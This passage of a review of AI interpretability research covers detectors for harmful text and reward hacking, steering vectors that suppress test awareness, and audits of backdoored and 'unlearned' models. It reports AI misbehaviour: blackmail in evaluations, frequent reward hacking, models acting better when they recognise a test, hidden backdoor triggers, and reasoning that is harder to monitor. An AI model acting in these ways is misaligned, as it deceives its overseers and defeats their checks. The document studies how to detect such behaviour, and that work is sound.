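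Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons in open-weight models could detect harmful text without labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated each neuron most, its automated description and a readout of what it contributes to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

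A neuron could therefore serve as a first detector when developers face a new kind of misuse and have no examples of it yet. Once they have collected examples, they should train a classifier. A neuron chosen from its description alone could be the wrong one to monitor. Only one of the "desperation" features, for example, led Claude to blackmail.

Shone and Dunlap also studied a task closer to auditing. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, using models that researchers had deliberately given hidden faults. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which aim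 to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This comparison requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

Researchers at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes for reward hacking, where a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three leading open-weight models and three tests of agents. Its definition is broad and includes recognising an evaluation or copying a solution from memory.

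The researchers found a direction in activation space by comparing average activations on simple, artificial code examples. The internet passages that activated it most included one about designing computers to do well on speed tests, so the direction seems to represent more than a coding habit. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that monitors of written reasoning missed, and that they generalised well beyond their training data.

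Because reward hacking is so common, false alarms are much less likely to outnumber genuine ones than they are with rare deception. But a large number of transcripts can still produce many false alarms. Anthropic's investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts, according to Goodfire. At that scale, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 481,000 false alarms.

A mistake during training also does less harm. Goodfire suggests pausing a run or repairing a test that encourages cheating, so a false alarm would waste some computing time. Blocking a customer's work or missing an attack on a live system would be worse, so a probe that is reliable enough for training may not be reliable enough for deployment without other layers of defence.

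### Steering in tests and in deployment

Steering has already affected how a company assessed a commercial model before release. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%, according to Google DeepMind. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

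Steering in such a test may leave the model partly aware that it is being tested, in which case the developer will underestimate how often it misbehaves. Steering may also have side effects that cause misbehaviour and make the model look worse than it is. DeepMind's team regards telling these two errors apart as a core difficulty. Several steering vectors stopped Claude from writing that it was in a test but did not lead it to blackmail, so the estimate of misbehaviour depends on which vector the researchers choose.

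Anthropic checked some of this in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Its researchers added steering vectors at every layer, with a strength of 1 defined as the average length of an activation vector at the middle layer. The text generally stayed coherent at a strength of 0.1 in either direction. They then tried strengths from 0 to −0.1 on nine alignment evaluations. On six, Claude showed almost no awareness of being tested even without steering. On the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced both the awareness Claude expressed in writing and the awareness the NLA detected. This is good evidence that the vectors reduced awareness, but steering can have side effects even when the text stays coherent.

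In a test like this, researchers choose the prompts and the steering strength and can discard a bad run, whereas a steered product would have to work on whatever its users type. A public demonstration on Neuronpedia comes closer to product use. It lets visitors compare an ordinary version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with one whose activations are capped. The capped version gives fewer harmful or flattering replies. The cap acts only when activity along a chosen direction passes a limit, so it should disturb ordinary conversations less than constant steering would. Visitors can try to break it with their own prompts, but the demonstration doesn't show how often it would fail in a product.

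Neurons are convenient for steering because they need no training, and Shone and Dunlap found that they steer about as well as trained methods. But matching trained methods does not make neurons dependable, because in tests by Braun and colleagues, trained steering vectors pushed about a third of examples in the wrong direction.

A steering setting can transfer badly from one model to another. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from six questions that another team had used to detect such backdoors worked no better than random directions. No single steering setting disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking some of them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who needs this protection would not know the trigger. They also found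 that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. A developer who checked a steered product only on a test such as MMLU could release it with faults that users would notice at once.

### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. It now starts with a safety problem and chooses a measurable task to stand in for it, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers trained into a model. It tries the simplest methods first and uses more complicated ones only if those fail.

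Its experience with SAEs was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged progress mainly by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. Those scores improved, but the researchers could not tell what a given improvement meant in practice. They learned more from practical tests, such as the one in which SAE detectors did worse than linear probes on new jailbreaks. They still consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but they recommend building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

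The team acknowledges that this approach has its own generalisation problem. A lie detector could score perfectly on a task where models write "I should lie now" yet miss every lie from a model that plans more carefully. A measurable task helps only if success on it is also evidence of success on the real problem.

Anthropic's team gave different reasons in December 2026. Lindsey said the company increasingly needs interpretability to investigate real misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real people and attempts to hide forbidden actions. The team also worries that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

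Both teams now want results they can use soon, but they differ on how urgently they need to look inside models. DeepMind's researchers found that reading a model's written reasoning, including Gemini's, was surprisingly powerful. Anthropic's researchers expect it to become less so. If they are right, features will need to be more reliable, because monitoring written reasoning will catch fewer of the cases that features miss.

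### The case for full understanding

Some researchers think this change gives up too much. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that major scientific advances usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would change the world. On this view, a field will rarely make such advances if it requires each project to show a benefit within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could reduce the risks from AI substantially even if nobody solves the whole problem.

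*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability research has drawbacks that simpler methods avoid, so judging both by the same task scores favours methods that raise the score over those that explain the model. In its example, NLAs, nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and the verbaliser may generate false reports of the thoughts that a monitor is supposed to detect.

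Anthropic's own researchers raise the related concern that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even if other methods can find the trigger in its activations. More generally, an auditor can confirm a suspected fault by testing for it, but testing cannot show that a model has no other faults. Only a fairly complete account of how the model works could support that claim, which is the best reason to keep looking for one.

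Researchers disagree about whether such an account is possible. DeepMind's team cites the persistent errors of SAEs and the way models compensate when a part is removed as reasons for doubt. Cammarata replies that the field may have mistaken the faults of particular networks and tools for a general limit. Researchers once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

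DeepMind's team does not rule out that ambitious work will succeed, but would judge it by what it achieves on practical tasks.
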